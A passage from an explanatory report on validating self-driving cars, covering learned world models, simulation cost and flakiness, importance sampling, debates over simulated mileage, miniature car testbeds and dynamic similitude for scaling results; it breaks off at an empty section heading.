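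Learned world models fill those gaps by generating scenes that were never recorded. A neural network trained on large amounts of video predicts what the sensors would register next, given the scene so far and the car's latest action. In February, Waymo (2026) announced such a model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe the scene they want in words. They can turn noon into night, convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, or put a tornado or an elephant in front of the car.

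Waymo can therefore use the model to test situations that its fleet has never encountered. But the model only predicts what those situations would look like, and its images can be convincing and still wrong. If the network makes a wet road look too dull, or a pedestrian accelerate too smoothly, an engineer can't trace the error to a line of code. Waymo's announcement shows many generated scenes but gives no error rates. Waymo does acknowledge that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, and describes a more efficient version of the model for them.

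Wayve, Nvidia and Tesla, like Waymo, have built learned world models for driving, while Waabi's simulator reconstructs scenes from sensor recordings. General-purpose models are also improving. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Genie 3's successor in October, with more advanced physics and more natural human motion. Both improvements would matter for a pedestrian test, but a model made for exploring imaginary worlds still has to match a particular lidar and a particular street.

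### What a run costs

Sorokin and colleagues ran more than 27,000 simulations in about 480 hours on one computer with a high-end consumer graphics card, or about 64 seconds per run. If such a computer costs $1 an hour to rent (an assumed price), the whole experiment would cost about $480, or less than two cents a run. If the runs don't depend on each other's results, 100 computers could do the same work in under five hours for about the same money.

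Simulations take longer to run when the driving software is more demanding. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports average run times from 1 minute for a simple lane-keeping test to 12 minutes for Transfuser, an end-to-end autonomous driving system. The study's 41,000 runs add up to about 78 days of computing on one machine.

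Even at two cents a run, simulating billions of miles is expensive. A simulation that runs in real time at 25 miles per hour covers 25 miles in each computer-hour. Ten billion miles would take 400 million computer-hours and, at the same assumed price, cost $400 million. Waymo says it has simulated tens of billions of miles. Either much of that driving runs faster than real time or in less detail, or the computing budget is very large, and the mileage figure alone doesn't show which.

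Less detailed simulation saves time but can miss failures. Sorokin and colleagues compared simple simulators, which give the ADS the true positions of objects and use simplified vehicle motion, with detailed ones. They looked for failures with an evolutionary search, which kept the scenarios where the car came closest to failing, then combined and altered them. Each method had the same time, from 2.5 to 6 hours depending on the scenario, and a failure counted only if it also occurred in the detailed simulator. The figures below are averages over six searches.

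| Scenario | Seconds per test, simple | Seconds per test, detailed | Failures found, simple only | Failures found, detailed only | Failures found, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses ahead | 16 | 30 | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Slower car cuts in | 15 | 28 | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 80 | 320 | 6 | 16 | 44 |

The last column shows SimFusion, the researchers' own method. They trained a classifier to predict whether the two simulators would produce the same verdict on a scenario. SimFusion ran the scenario on the simple simulator if the classifier's confidence in a match was high enough, and on the detailed one otherwise.

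The simple simulators were two to four times faster but found far fewer failures. They agreed with the detailed ones on 62% of scenarios for one ADS and 79% for the other, but nearly all of that agreement was on tests the car passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and the simple ones reproduced at most a quarter of the failures found in the detailed ones. Switching between simple and detailed simulators didn't remove the problem. When the researchers used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of tests that had passed in the simple one, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the highway tests failed. The detailed simulator is itself only a model, so these figures measure disagreement between two simulations, not error against a real car.

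SimFusion also needs preparation. Training its classifier for the pedestrian scenario meant first running scenarios in both simulators, which took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raised the computing time per confirmed failure from 44 seconds to 62, and further searches would lower it. For a commercial developer, most of the fixed cost is paying specialists to model streets, sensors, vehicles and traffic, then check the models against measurements. This cost recurs because a new lidar or a vehicle with different brakes needs a new model and new checks.

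### Making rare events common

Making each run inexpensive does not by itself solve the problem of rare events. Suppose a pedestrian steps out once in every 10,000 times a car passes a parked van, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases. The crash rate is then one in 100,000 passes. Measuring it to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, as in the road-mileage calculation, and therefore about 9.6 million simulated passes. In nearly all of them, no pedestrian steps out.

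Importance sampling avoids most of those runs. The tester makes the dangerous event far more common than it really is, then gives each crash less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation, the estimated crash rate after n runs is

(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

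In the example, suppose the tester makes the pedestrian step out in half of all runs. A thousand runs then contain about 500 such events and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is one in 100,000 as before. The tester needs only about 1,900 runs to collect 96 crashes, roughly 5,000 times fewer.

Real traffic is harder to handle because many road users make a choice at every step. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q for all the choices the tester has altered. If 100 altered choices each have a ratio of 1.1, the weight is nearly 14,000, and if each has a ratio of 0.9, it is less than 0.00003. A few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate and make it useless, so the tester has to alter choices rarely, and only at moments that matter.

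In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to control the vehicles around the car being tested and to decide when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and reward, worked poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. Their method measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. They also used it on test tracks with a physical car surrounded by virtual vehicles.

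SimFusion instead aims to reduce the resources each run needs. In the pedestrian scenario, about 60% of the tests it chose were confirmed failures. This is not a crash rate, because the search favors situations where failures are likely and does not record how probable each situation is in traffic. The failures alone are enough for an engineer who wants to fix faults, but comparing a car with human drivers also requires those probabilities.

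Those weights come from a model of traffic, so errors in the model carry over to the estimate. If the model has pedestrians stepping out once in 10,000 passes and real pedestrians do so three times, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Behaviour missing from the model is a worse problem. If no simulated pedestrian ever turns back halfway across, p is zero for every such case, and those crashes add nothing to the estimate however long the simulation runs. A developer can check common behaviour in the model, such as the gaps drivers leave and how often they brake hard, against recorded driving, but the rare behaviour that causes crashes has the fewest recordings to check against.

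### Why identical runs can end differently

Many driving simulators are flaky, in part because they run on game engines, whose designers care more about smooth motion than about exact repetition.

Repeated runs of the same simulation can differ because of timing. A game engine may set the length of each physics step according to how long the previous image took to draw. At 40 km/h, a car moves 19 centimetres in a sixtieth of a second but 56 centimetres in a twentieth, so a brief slowdown in the computer changes where the car is when its brakes come on. Parallel processing can also make runs differ, because processor cores that share the work can finish in a different order each time. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, so tiny differences appear and can grow. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone does not make runs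 differ, since the same operations in the same order give the same error every time.

Researchers repeated six CARLA scenarios 1,000 times each, using a fixed time step and varying the load on the computer. In scenarios with only pedestrians, the pedestrians followed practically identical paths each time. When a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of a vehicle's position reached 59 centimetres. The spread stayed below a centimetre in every scenario when they kept the computer at or below 75% of its capacity and excluded everything after a collision. Running as many simulations as possible on each machine saves money but can make the results less repeatable.

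Some of these deviations are easy to miss. In a preliminary trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were virtually identical and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A deviation matters most when it changes a test from a pass to a failure. Amini and colleagues ran each test ten times in five set-ups and counted how often that happened. Each row shows the range across different requirements, such as staying in lane or keeping a safe distance.

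| Simulator and driving software | Number of tests | Average minutes per run | Tests with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 1.5 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1,000 | 5.6 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 12 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in controller | 1,000 | 2 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, lane-keeping only | 1,000 | 1 | 1% |

Other measurements of flakiness vary as widely. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none in the simpler simulator MetaDrive. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate of 1% to 5%. There is no typical rate because flakiness depends on the simulator, the driving software,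 the scenario and the criterion for failure, so testers have to measure it for each set-up.

Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests, whose results changed between runs, and found physically impossible events in only one, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In 28 of the others, the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as a car narrowly missing another vehicle in one run and hitting it in the next. These differences may come from real weaknesses that show up only when the timing is unlucky, rather than from glitches. Running each Pylot test ten times and keeping the worst result revealed 66 failures to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, compared with 19 from single runs.

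The result of a flaky test is therefore better reported as a probability. If a car fails a scenario in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the fault nine times out of ten, and it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it. But that 10% reflects the timing of a particular computer, so it doesn't estimate how often the car would fail on a road, where the variation has other causes.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem when they are looking for the cause of a failure. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages that reached an autonomous driving system's planner during simulated tests, then fed the same messages to the planner alone. This reproduced all 658 collision failures reliably and cut the time needed to reproduce them by 44% to 78%. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running the same test in several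 simulators and putting more trust in results on which they agree. This filters out errors specific to one simulator but not errors the simulators share.

Testers also need to check that the intended test took place, because a car could pass a pedestrian test in which no pedestrian appeared. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene.

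### Do billions of simulated miles prove anything?

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, thinks simulated mileage does not prove safety. In October 2026 he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident was technically meaningless. 肖 (2026) reports in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* that Sifakis wants developers to relate simulated miles to real ones and to state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. More fundamentally, he objects that driving has no accepted coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests have included every kind of dangerous situation. He argues that without one, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

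His first demand is easy to justify, because a billion miles on an empty, dry road would be little evidence of how a car handles a crowded street in the rain. An accident-free mile is also weak evidence if nothing in it tested the car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that reaches a green light in time to pass without changing speed. It would get through whether or not it had noticed the light. Tests can also be too hard. If a pedestrian appears 5 metres in front of a car doing 40 km/h, the car cannot stop in time however well it is driven, so a crash shows nothing about the quality of the software.

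Coverage is more difficult. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) define it as a function that scores a set of tests from 0 to 1 by how much of the system's relevant behaviour they explore. For ordinary software, the score might be the share of the program's branches that the tests run. For the pedestrian scenario, a tester could choose 10 walking speeds, 10 distances, 5 levels of light, 3 degrees of wetness and 4 sizes of van. That makes 6,000 combinations, and testing 3,000 of them would give a coverage of 0.5. But the score applies only to the combinations the tester chose, so even a coverage of 1 would not include a pedestrian who turns back.

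A grid also leaves gaps between its points. If the car stops for a pedestrian at 14 metres and at 16, a tester would like to assume that it stops at 15. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems for two properties that would support such assumptions. Rationality means that a car that passes a hard test also passes easier versions of it. Determinacy means that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the systems lacked these properties. The researchers conclude that strong guarantees are impossible at present, and recommend designing future systems to have both properties.

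Sifakis has a stake in the industry. Since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao, a ride-hailing company that plans to expand from about a hundred robotaxis to 100,000 by 2030. He thinks CaoCao is right to start with one task, picking up and dropping off passengers, and to check simulated tests against tests with real vehicles. He counts about 15 basic driving manoeuvres that a developer could verify separately, but says that combinations of them are harder to verify. Fifteen manoeuvres make 3,375 possible sequences of three, without counting variations in traffic or weather.

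Waymo made the developers' case two months before the interview, so it was not responding directly to Sifakis. It argues that nobody can find every unusual case by driving on roads, and that closed-loop simulation reveals some of the rarest before a car meets them. Waymo uses an AI "critic" to look for mistakes in both simulated and real driving, which partly connects the two. It also bases some of its simulations on real drives, and describes simulation as only one of three pillars of its approach to safety.

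This is a good case for using simulation to find faults. A developer who finds a fault in simulation and confirms it on a physical car has learned something useful, however few situations the simulation covers. The case for concluding that few faults remain is weaker. A simulation that starts from a real drive still depends on models for everything after the car departs from the recording, and Waymo's account of its methods includes no criterion for judging coverage.

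A developer testing on public roads doesn't need such a criterion, because the vehicles encounter situations as often as they occur in real traffic, including ones nobody thought of. The developer can therefore estimate a fleet's crash rate by counting crashes. Simulated miles can support the same kind of estimate only if the traffic model gets those frequencies right, so Sifakis's demand for a link to real driving matters more than the number of miles simulated.

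Waymo's recalls in 2026 illustrate that being able to simulate a situation does not mean having dealt with it. In February the company presented a simulated cul-de-sac full of flood water and floating furniture. In May it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some of them could not avoid flooded roads, and in June it issued another recall over freeway construction zones, both ordinary hazards. 具身研习社 (2026), in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, notes that a car may enter a construction zone because it fails to recognise the barriers, or because it recognises them but prioritises avoiding something else. A simulated road closure with clear barriers and no other traffic might expose the first fault and miss the second.

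## What can a miniature testbed show that a simulator cannot?

A simulator reproduces only the effects that someone has modelled. If nobody has measured how long a car's steering takes to respond, the simulated car may steer instantly. A miniature car has a steering delay whether or not anyone has noticed it, as well as noisy sensors, limited computing power and a battery that runs down. It can also hit a figurine or another miniature car without hurting anyone. But a full-size car won't necessarily have the same delays and noise.

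### The parts of a testbed

Most miniature cars start as radio-controlled models. The builder keeps the chassis, then adds a computer, sensors and control electronics. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, describe a testbed named CIVAT that they built at KAIST, a South Korean university. It has five main parts:

- Cars 30 centimetres long, at 1:15 of full size. Each has a depth camera, a motion sensor, a wheel encoder to measure speed, and an onboard computer that plans the car's path.
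- A model road of 6 by 5.5 metres, which represents an area of 90 by 82.5 metres. It has a four-way intersection without traffic lights and a ring road, printed on a surface with roughly the grip of asphalt.
- Motion-capture cameras that measure where each car is.
- A roadside unit, which is a lidar on a one-metre pole with a powerful computer. It watches the intersection and tells the cars how fast to go.
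- A Wi-Fi network, over which the cars and the roadside unit exchange messages ten times a second.

Other laboratories run the planning on computers outside the car. *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving* (Hyldmar, He and Prorok, 2019) describes 16 cars built at the University of Cambridge, each 20 centimetres long and without cameras or lidar. A workstation receives the cars' positions from a motion capture system 100 times a second, runs a separate planner for each car and sends motor commands by radio. The CPM Lab, which began at RWTH Aachen University and is now in Munich, gives each car its own planning computer but keeps it off the car to save weight.

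Miniature testbeds trade tracking precision against cost. Motion capture locates the Cambridge cars to within 0.2 millimetres. The CPM Lab uses one ceiling camera and four lights on each car. Three lights show the car's position and direction, and the fourth identifies the car by blinking at its own frequency. This system costs much less, but its error can reach 3 centimetres, which at 1:18 scale is equivalent to about half a metre on a full-size road.

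*A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Mokhtarian, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares 23 testbeds on 62 characteristics, such as sensors, number of vehicles and battery life. Seven of the testbeds are for swarms of small robots rather than cars. Researchers use 21 of the 23 to study planning and control, but only nine to study computer vision. An external tracking system suits planning and control research because it lets researchers test a planner without first solving perception. Because many miniature experiments rely on such tracking, they give no evidence about whether a car can navigate with its own sensors.

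### Platforms and prices

Several of the researchers who surveyed miniature testbeds also built the ones they describe, and they avoid ranking the platforms, which differ too much for a single ranking anyway. The table compares seven of them.

| Platform | Size ratio | Number of cars | Onboard sensors | Price per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboRacer (formerly F1TENTH) | 1:10 | Varies | Lidar, camera | $3,000–3,800 in parts, $6,000 assembled (2026) |
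| DART (Delft) | 1:10 | Varies | Lidar, camera, motion sensor, wheel encoder | About €700 in parts (2024) |
| CIVAT (KAIST) | 1:15 | Up to 5 in tests | Depth camera, motion sensor, wheel encoder | $1,507 in parts (2025) |
| CPM Lab (Munich) | 1:18 | Up to 20 | Motion sensor, odometer | Not given |
| Mixed-reality arena (Turin) | 1:18 | Not given | Not given; ceiling cameras track the cars | Not given |
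| Cambridge Minicar | 1:24 | 16 | None | $76 in parts (2019) |
| Duckietown | Small robot, not a scaled car | Varies | Camera, distance sensor, motion sensor, wheel encoders | $749 list price (2026) |

RoboRacer is the best known, and estimates of its price vary. *Teaching Autonomous Systems Hands-On* (Betz, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) puts the hardware at about $3,500 in one passage and around $5,000 in another. *TEACar* (Zhang, Ruyle and colleagues, 2026) gives about $3,000, and *NeoRacer* (Bandyopadhyay, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives $3,800 for the parts and $6,000 for an assembled car. Both 2026 teams developed alternatives to RoboRacer, so they have a reason to stress its cost, but their figures for parts lie on either side of the lower 2022 estimate. The price has therefore changed little. Cheaper options now include TEACar, at about $1,200 without a lidar, and NeoRacer, at $2,700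 assembled with a lidar.

Duckietown's *Duckiebot (DB26-J)* page lists the 2026 version at $749 and offers it with or without the computer, assembled or in parts. A Duckiebot turns by driving its two wheels at different speeds, which is fine for teaching lane-following but makes it a poor model of a car that steers with its front wheels.

The price per car leaves out much of a testbed's cost. CIVAT's roadside unit costs $10,167, more than the price of five of its cars. The 16 Cambridge cars cost about $1,200 in total, but they can't drive themselves without the motion-capture system. Even so, these testbeds cost far less than a full-size facility. Hyldmar and colleagues cite the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, which cost $10 million and covers 32 acres.

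### Effects that come with the hardware

In *DART*, Lyons, Niesten and Ferranti (2024) steered their car slowly from side to side and compared the commands with its actual turning. The motor lagged by only about 0.01 seconds, but the steering lagged by about 0.15 seconds, so at 3 metres per second the car would travel about 45 centimetres before it began to turn. It also responded differently to left and right commands, so the researchers had to fit a separate curve for each side.

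All of this can be simulated, and Lyons and colleagues used their measurements to build vehicle models for a simulator. But they needed a physical car to take those measurements, and the results led them to fit a better steering motor.

A two-week course at MIT revealed faults in an early NeoRacer. Fifteen students raced the cars at up to 6 metres per second. The camera took 30 images a second, so a car moved up to 20 centimetres between images, which was too far to detect lanes and obstacles reliably. Long races with several cars also overheated the board that distributes power. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues replaced the camera with one that takes 120 images a second and redesigned the board. A simulator could have shown the camera problem if someone had set the right speed and frame rate, but few driving simulators model the temperature of a circuit board.

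Testing on a small car can also reveal the effects of limited computing power. Zhang and colleagues ran three neural networks for steering on TEACar's computer and on the weaker computer of a Donkey Car, another small platform. The largest network took 2.8 milliseconds per image on TEACar and 16.7 on the Donkey Car. Both are fast enough for a camera that takes 30 images a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, but steering alone uses half of that time on the Donkey Car, which leaves little for detecting pedestrians. A tester who ran the software on a fast desktop would miss this problem, but could find it on a hardware-in-the-loop bench without a moving car.

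Radio links in a miniature testbed are also physical, but an indoor network can be less demanding on the software than one on the road. Hyldmar and colleagues noticed no communication delay with 16 cars. CIVAT uses ordinary Wi-Fi instead of the radio standards designed for vehicles, and Bae and colleagues plan to add artificial delays and lost messages to make it more realistic. The CPM Lab synchronises its computers and controls when they act on messages, which reduces the effect of network delays and makes experiments repeatable. This makes comparisons cleaner, but it also means the driving software is tested less on bad connections.

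### Five cars at an intersection

In CIVAT's first driving experiment, five connected cars drove through the intersection at up to 0.5 metres per second. The first car to enter had priority. For each later car, the roadside computer predicted the space it would occupy over the next three seconds, with a 30-centimetre safety margin. If this overlapped with the space of a car with higher priority, the computer lowered the later car's speed in steps of 0.1 metres per second until the two spaces no longer overlapped. All five cars crossed without a collision.

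The second experiment was harder because a person drove one of the five cars, and that car sent no messages. The roadside computer had to find it by elimination:

1. The lidar detected objects at the intersection.
2. The computer removed any detection within 13.5 centimetres of a position that a connected car had reported.
3. It then discarded any remaining detection more than 13.5 centimetres from the human-driven car's previous position, on the assumption that it was false.
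4. It treated what was left as the human-driven car, worked out which paths the car might take and kept the others out of all of them.

At 1.3 seconds, the human-driven car could still go straight or turn left, so the four connected cars stopped. By 3.8 seconds it was clearly turning left, and once it had crossed, the others proceeded in order. At 4.6 seconds, the lidar missed a connected car and detected a car that wasn't there. Neither error caused trouble, because the missed car had reported its own position and the third step removed the false detection. The whole calculation took at most 40 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds between messages.

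The researchers did not script those two lidar errors. In separate tests, the detector did worse when one car hid another or when cars were close together. A simulated lidar would make such mistakes only if its model included their causes. The experiment also tested whether radio and lidar could compensate for each other while both ran on physical equipment.

The demonstration did not measure reliability, however, because Bae and colleagues describe one run of each kind and give no failure rate. Under the rule for false detections, the computer could also mistake the human-driven car for one when it reappeared if the lidar had lost it for more than 0.27 seconds, the time it takes to move 13.5 centimetres at full speed. The connected cars got their positions from motion capture, so the experiment did not test how well an ADS can locate itself.

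### Selfish and cooperative drivers

The Cambridge fleet drove on a U-shaped road with two lanes, 16 and 17 metres long. Hyldmar and colleagues wanted to know whether traffic flows better when cars tell each other what they intend to do. They compared cooperative driving with an "egocentric" style in which each car reacts only to what the others are already doing. Each egocentric car set its acceleration with a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model:

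a = α × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the desired gap and α the car's maximum acceleration. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows and the car brakes. A second rule let the car change lanes if this would improve its progress enough, after allowing for the effect on other cars, and would not force the car behind to brake too hard.

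In the cooperative style, before trying to change lanes, a car announced a virtual copy of itself in the space it would move into. Cars behind the copy slowed down and cars ahead of it sped up, more strongly if the lane change was urgent. Hyldmar and colleagues report that cooperation improved traffic on the miniature road. They also let a person drive one of the cars.

The formulas did not work unchanged on physical cars. They originally left a gap of 10 centimetres behind a stationary car, which was too short for a Minicar to steer around it. A Minicar's tightest turn has a radius of 56 centimetres, so it travels about 29 centimetres forward while moving sideways by its own width. The researchers added an "escape distance" of up to 24 centimetres, which shrinks to zero as the car ahead approaches the following car's target speed. Because a lane change takes time, cars in both lanes also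 had to take account of a car moving between them.

A more detailed simulator could have revealed both problems, since turning circles and lane-change times are easy to model. The testbed's benefit was that nobody had to anticipate the problems. The cars got stuck or came too close, and the researchers could see why.

### Two policies that looked alike in simulation

The clearest case of a testbed exposing something a simulator had missed comes from a 1:25 model city at the University of Delaware. *Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018) studied a roundabout with two entrances. A group of cars approached each entrance, with an autonomous car in front and cars that imitated human drivers behind it. By slowing down at the right moment, an autonomous car could hold back its group and let the other group merge smoothly.

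The researchers used reinforcement learning in a traffic simulator to train two policies, or rules for choosing the autonomous cars' actions. They trained one with perfect information and exact control, and the other with random noise added to its observations and actions. In simulation, both learned to hold back one group for the other.

The researchers then ran the policies in the model city without further training. The policy trained without noise caused severe slowdowns and only occasionally managed the merge well. The policy trained with noise consistently managed it well, and reduced the average travel time by 5% and the longest by 22%.

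The original simulation gave little reason to expect such different results. The model city added sensor delays, friction and imperfect control, and one policy couldn't cope with them. Simulation also provided the remedy, since the successful policy had trained there with artificial noise. A developer could include a similar test in the simulator from the start, but would still need a physical trial to find out whether it used the right kind of noise.

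The result is limited as evidence about real roads. The "human" drivers were computer models in the simulation, and motion capture gave the controllers every car's position to within a millimetre. Jang and colleagues therefore tested whether a traffic policy works with physical vehicles, but not whether it works with people. A follow-up in the same city, *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019), released each group of cars after a random delay to vary the conditions. The city can run up to 35 cars, so researchers can study traffic patterns that would require a large fleet at full size.

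### Adding virtual pedestrians

A miniature testbed can also use mixed reality. On 3 September 2026, Tramacere, Tonoli and Castellanos Molina presented *Testing Autonomous Driving Control Algorithms with Scaled Vehicles*, which describes a 6 by 5 metre arena at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy. Physical 1:18 scale cars drive there while a computer runs a matching virtual world with pedestrians and other vehicles. When a virtual pedestrian steps out, the physical car has to brake or swerve.

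This lets testers repeat the scene behind the parked van with identical timing and without building a moving figurine. The researchers report collision-avoidance and overtaking manoeuvres with moving obstacles. As in other mixed-reality tests, the inserted pedestrian is the least realistic part, so the arena is better for testing control than perception.

### Batteries, floor space and time

A model car needs charging, repairs and someone to put it back at the start. According to Mokhtarian and colleagues, a RoboRacer usually runs for less than an hour on one charge. The CPM Lab's cars run for up to five hours when new, but their running time falls by more than half in three years. Mokhtarian and colleagues recommend batteries that staff can swap.

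In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), four cars drove continuously around a figure-eight track, and all of them stopped if one had a fault. This happened rarely, usually because a battery had run out. Faults would stop more runs with a larger fleet. If each car had a 1% chance of failing during a run, a fault would stop about 4% of runs with four cars and 15% with sixteen.

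Repairs can take longer than experiments. A RoboRacer contains parts from more than a dozen suppliers, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that broken parts often put a car out of service for weeks. Their claim is plausible, though it also helps them sell their own car, whose parts come from a single source. Building a Cambridge Minicar takes about three hours, so the full fleet of sixteen takes about 48.

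Larger cars need larger rooms. A RoboRacer's tightest turn has a radius of 1.2 metres, compared with 55 centimetres for TEACar, so a U-turn takes more than twice the width. Some experiments also need a lot of space. To study cars driving in convoy, researchers at Delft needed a straight road longer than their motion-capture system would typically cover, so the cars had to locate themselves by lidar, which works only at low to medium speeds.

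Time is the tightest limit on a miniature testbed, because physical cars can't run faster than real time. Suppose each test takes a minute, including putting the cars back. A team could do 480 tests in an eight-hour day and would need about 56 working days for the 27,000 runs in Sorokin and colleagues' simulation study. An operator paid $40 an hour (an assumed wage) would add 67 cents to each test, whereas a simulated run costs less than two cents. A developer can also rent 100 more computers for an afternoon to run simulations in parallel, but can't rent extra model cities.

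### Who uses miniature testbeds?

Universities are the main users of miniature testbeds. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) surveys RoboRacer's use in research, courses and international competitions. Duckietown says more than 300 universities have used its robots. At KAIST, the CIVAT team built a second copy of its testbed for a student contest. The CPM Lab lets people run experiments over the internet, so a research group can try its software on physical cars without buying any.

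Betz and colleagues surveyed 48 students at four universities that taught a RoboRacer course. More than 80% strongly agreed that the hardware motivated them, but only half strongly agreed that racing helped them understand the subject. Winning often depended on simple algorithms and a lot of trial and error.

There is little public evidence that companies use miniature cars to validate vehicles for the road. Betz and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute, mention an effort in industry to test driver-assistance systems on small vehicles, but they don't name a company's test programme or give any results. They also propose miniature cars as a stage between simulation and track testing, and as a way to train new employees. Tramacere and colleagues designed the Turin arena to fit carmakers' development process, but it is a university project.

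The differences between a laboratory and a street may help explain this. Mokhtarian and colleagues found that none of the testbeds they examined had the mix of drivers, pedestrians and cyclists found in real traffic, and most are indoors under controlled light. A company that already has a simulator and a test track would need a good reason to maintain a miniature testbed as well. One possible reason is that a RoboRacer can run Autoware, which some full-size vehicles also use. A developer could then look for timing and integration faults in much of the same code before running it on a full-size car.

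## Which results from a miniature car apply to a full-size one?

A RoboRacer is a tenth the size of a full-size car. At 3 metres per second, it behaves like a full-size car at about 34 km/h in a braking test and about 45 km/h in a test of steering response. Both speeds are well below the 108 km/h obtained by multiplying the model's speed by ten. To apply a result from the model to a full-size car, a tester has to know which physical quantities determine the result and whether the model has them in the right proportions.

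### Comparing ratios instead of sizes

Ship designers faced the same problem with model hulls in the nineteenth century. The general solution, the Buckingham Pi theorem of 1914, shows how to rewrite the equations of a physical system using only dimensionless groups (ratios without units). If two systems obey the same equations and all their groups match, they move in the same way once distances and times are rescaled, which engineers call dynamic similitude.

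Brennan and Alleyne (1999), in *A Scaled Testbed for Vehicle Control*, applied the theorem to model cars. They used a fuller version of the bicycle model that includes the sideways forces on the tyres. Its quantities are:

- m, the mass of the car;
- U, its forward speed;
- a and b, the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles;
- L, the wheelbase, which is a + b;
- C, the cornering stiffness of the two tyres on an axle, which is the sideways force they produce per radian of angle between where they point and where they travel;
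- I, the moment of inertia about a vertical axis, which measures how hard it is to start or stop the car's rotation.

Every quantity can be measured in units taken from the car itself. The unit of mass is m, the unit of length is the wheelbase L, and the unit of time is L/U, the time the car takes to travel one wheelbase. The unit of force is then mU²/L. Cornering stiffness C is a force per radian, and radians are dimensionless, so dividing C by this unit gives the group CL/(mU²), with one for each axle. The other three groups are a/L, b/L and I/(mL²).

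A car's shape and mass distribution fix a/L, b/L and I/(mL²), but CL/(mU²) also depends on speed. A tester can therefore match it by choosing the right speed:

U(full-size) = U(model) × √[(CL/m of full-size car) / (CL/m of model)]

Brennan (2004), in *Similarity Conditions for Comparing Closed Loop Vehicle Roll and Pitch Dynamics*, uses NHTSA measurements of production vehicles to give an average CL/m of 146 m²/s² for the front axle and 160 m²/s² for the rear. The corresponding values for a RoboRacer are 8.3 and 8.9 m²/s², based on parameters listed in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) under the car's old name, F1TENTH. At 3 m/s, the model therefore matches a full-size car travelling at 12.6 m/s for the front axle and 12.7 m/s for the rear, or about 45 km/h.

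| Group | What it describes | Average production vehicle at 12.6 m/s | RoboRacer at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/L | Distance from centre of gravity to front axle | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| b/L | Distance from centre of gravity to rear axle | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| CL/(mU²), front | Front tyre forces relative to inertia | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| CL/(mU²), rear | Rear tyre forces relative to inertia | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| I/(mL²) | Resistance to turning | 0.25 | 0.12 |

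The model matches well except in the last row. Nearly all production vehicles have a value there between 0.17 and 0.32. The RoboRacer's is lower, so it starts to rotate much more easily than a real car does. Adding about 1.5 kilograms to a 3.7-kilogram car would correct this, with half the weight 25 centimetres ahead of the centre of gravity and half 25 centimetres behind. The extra mass would also change the tyre groups, so the tester would have to recalculate the equivalent speed.

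### Three equivalent speeds for one car

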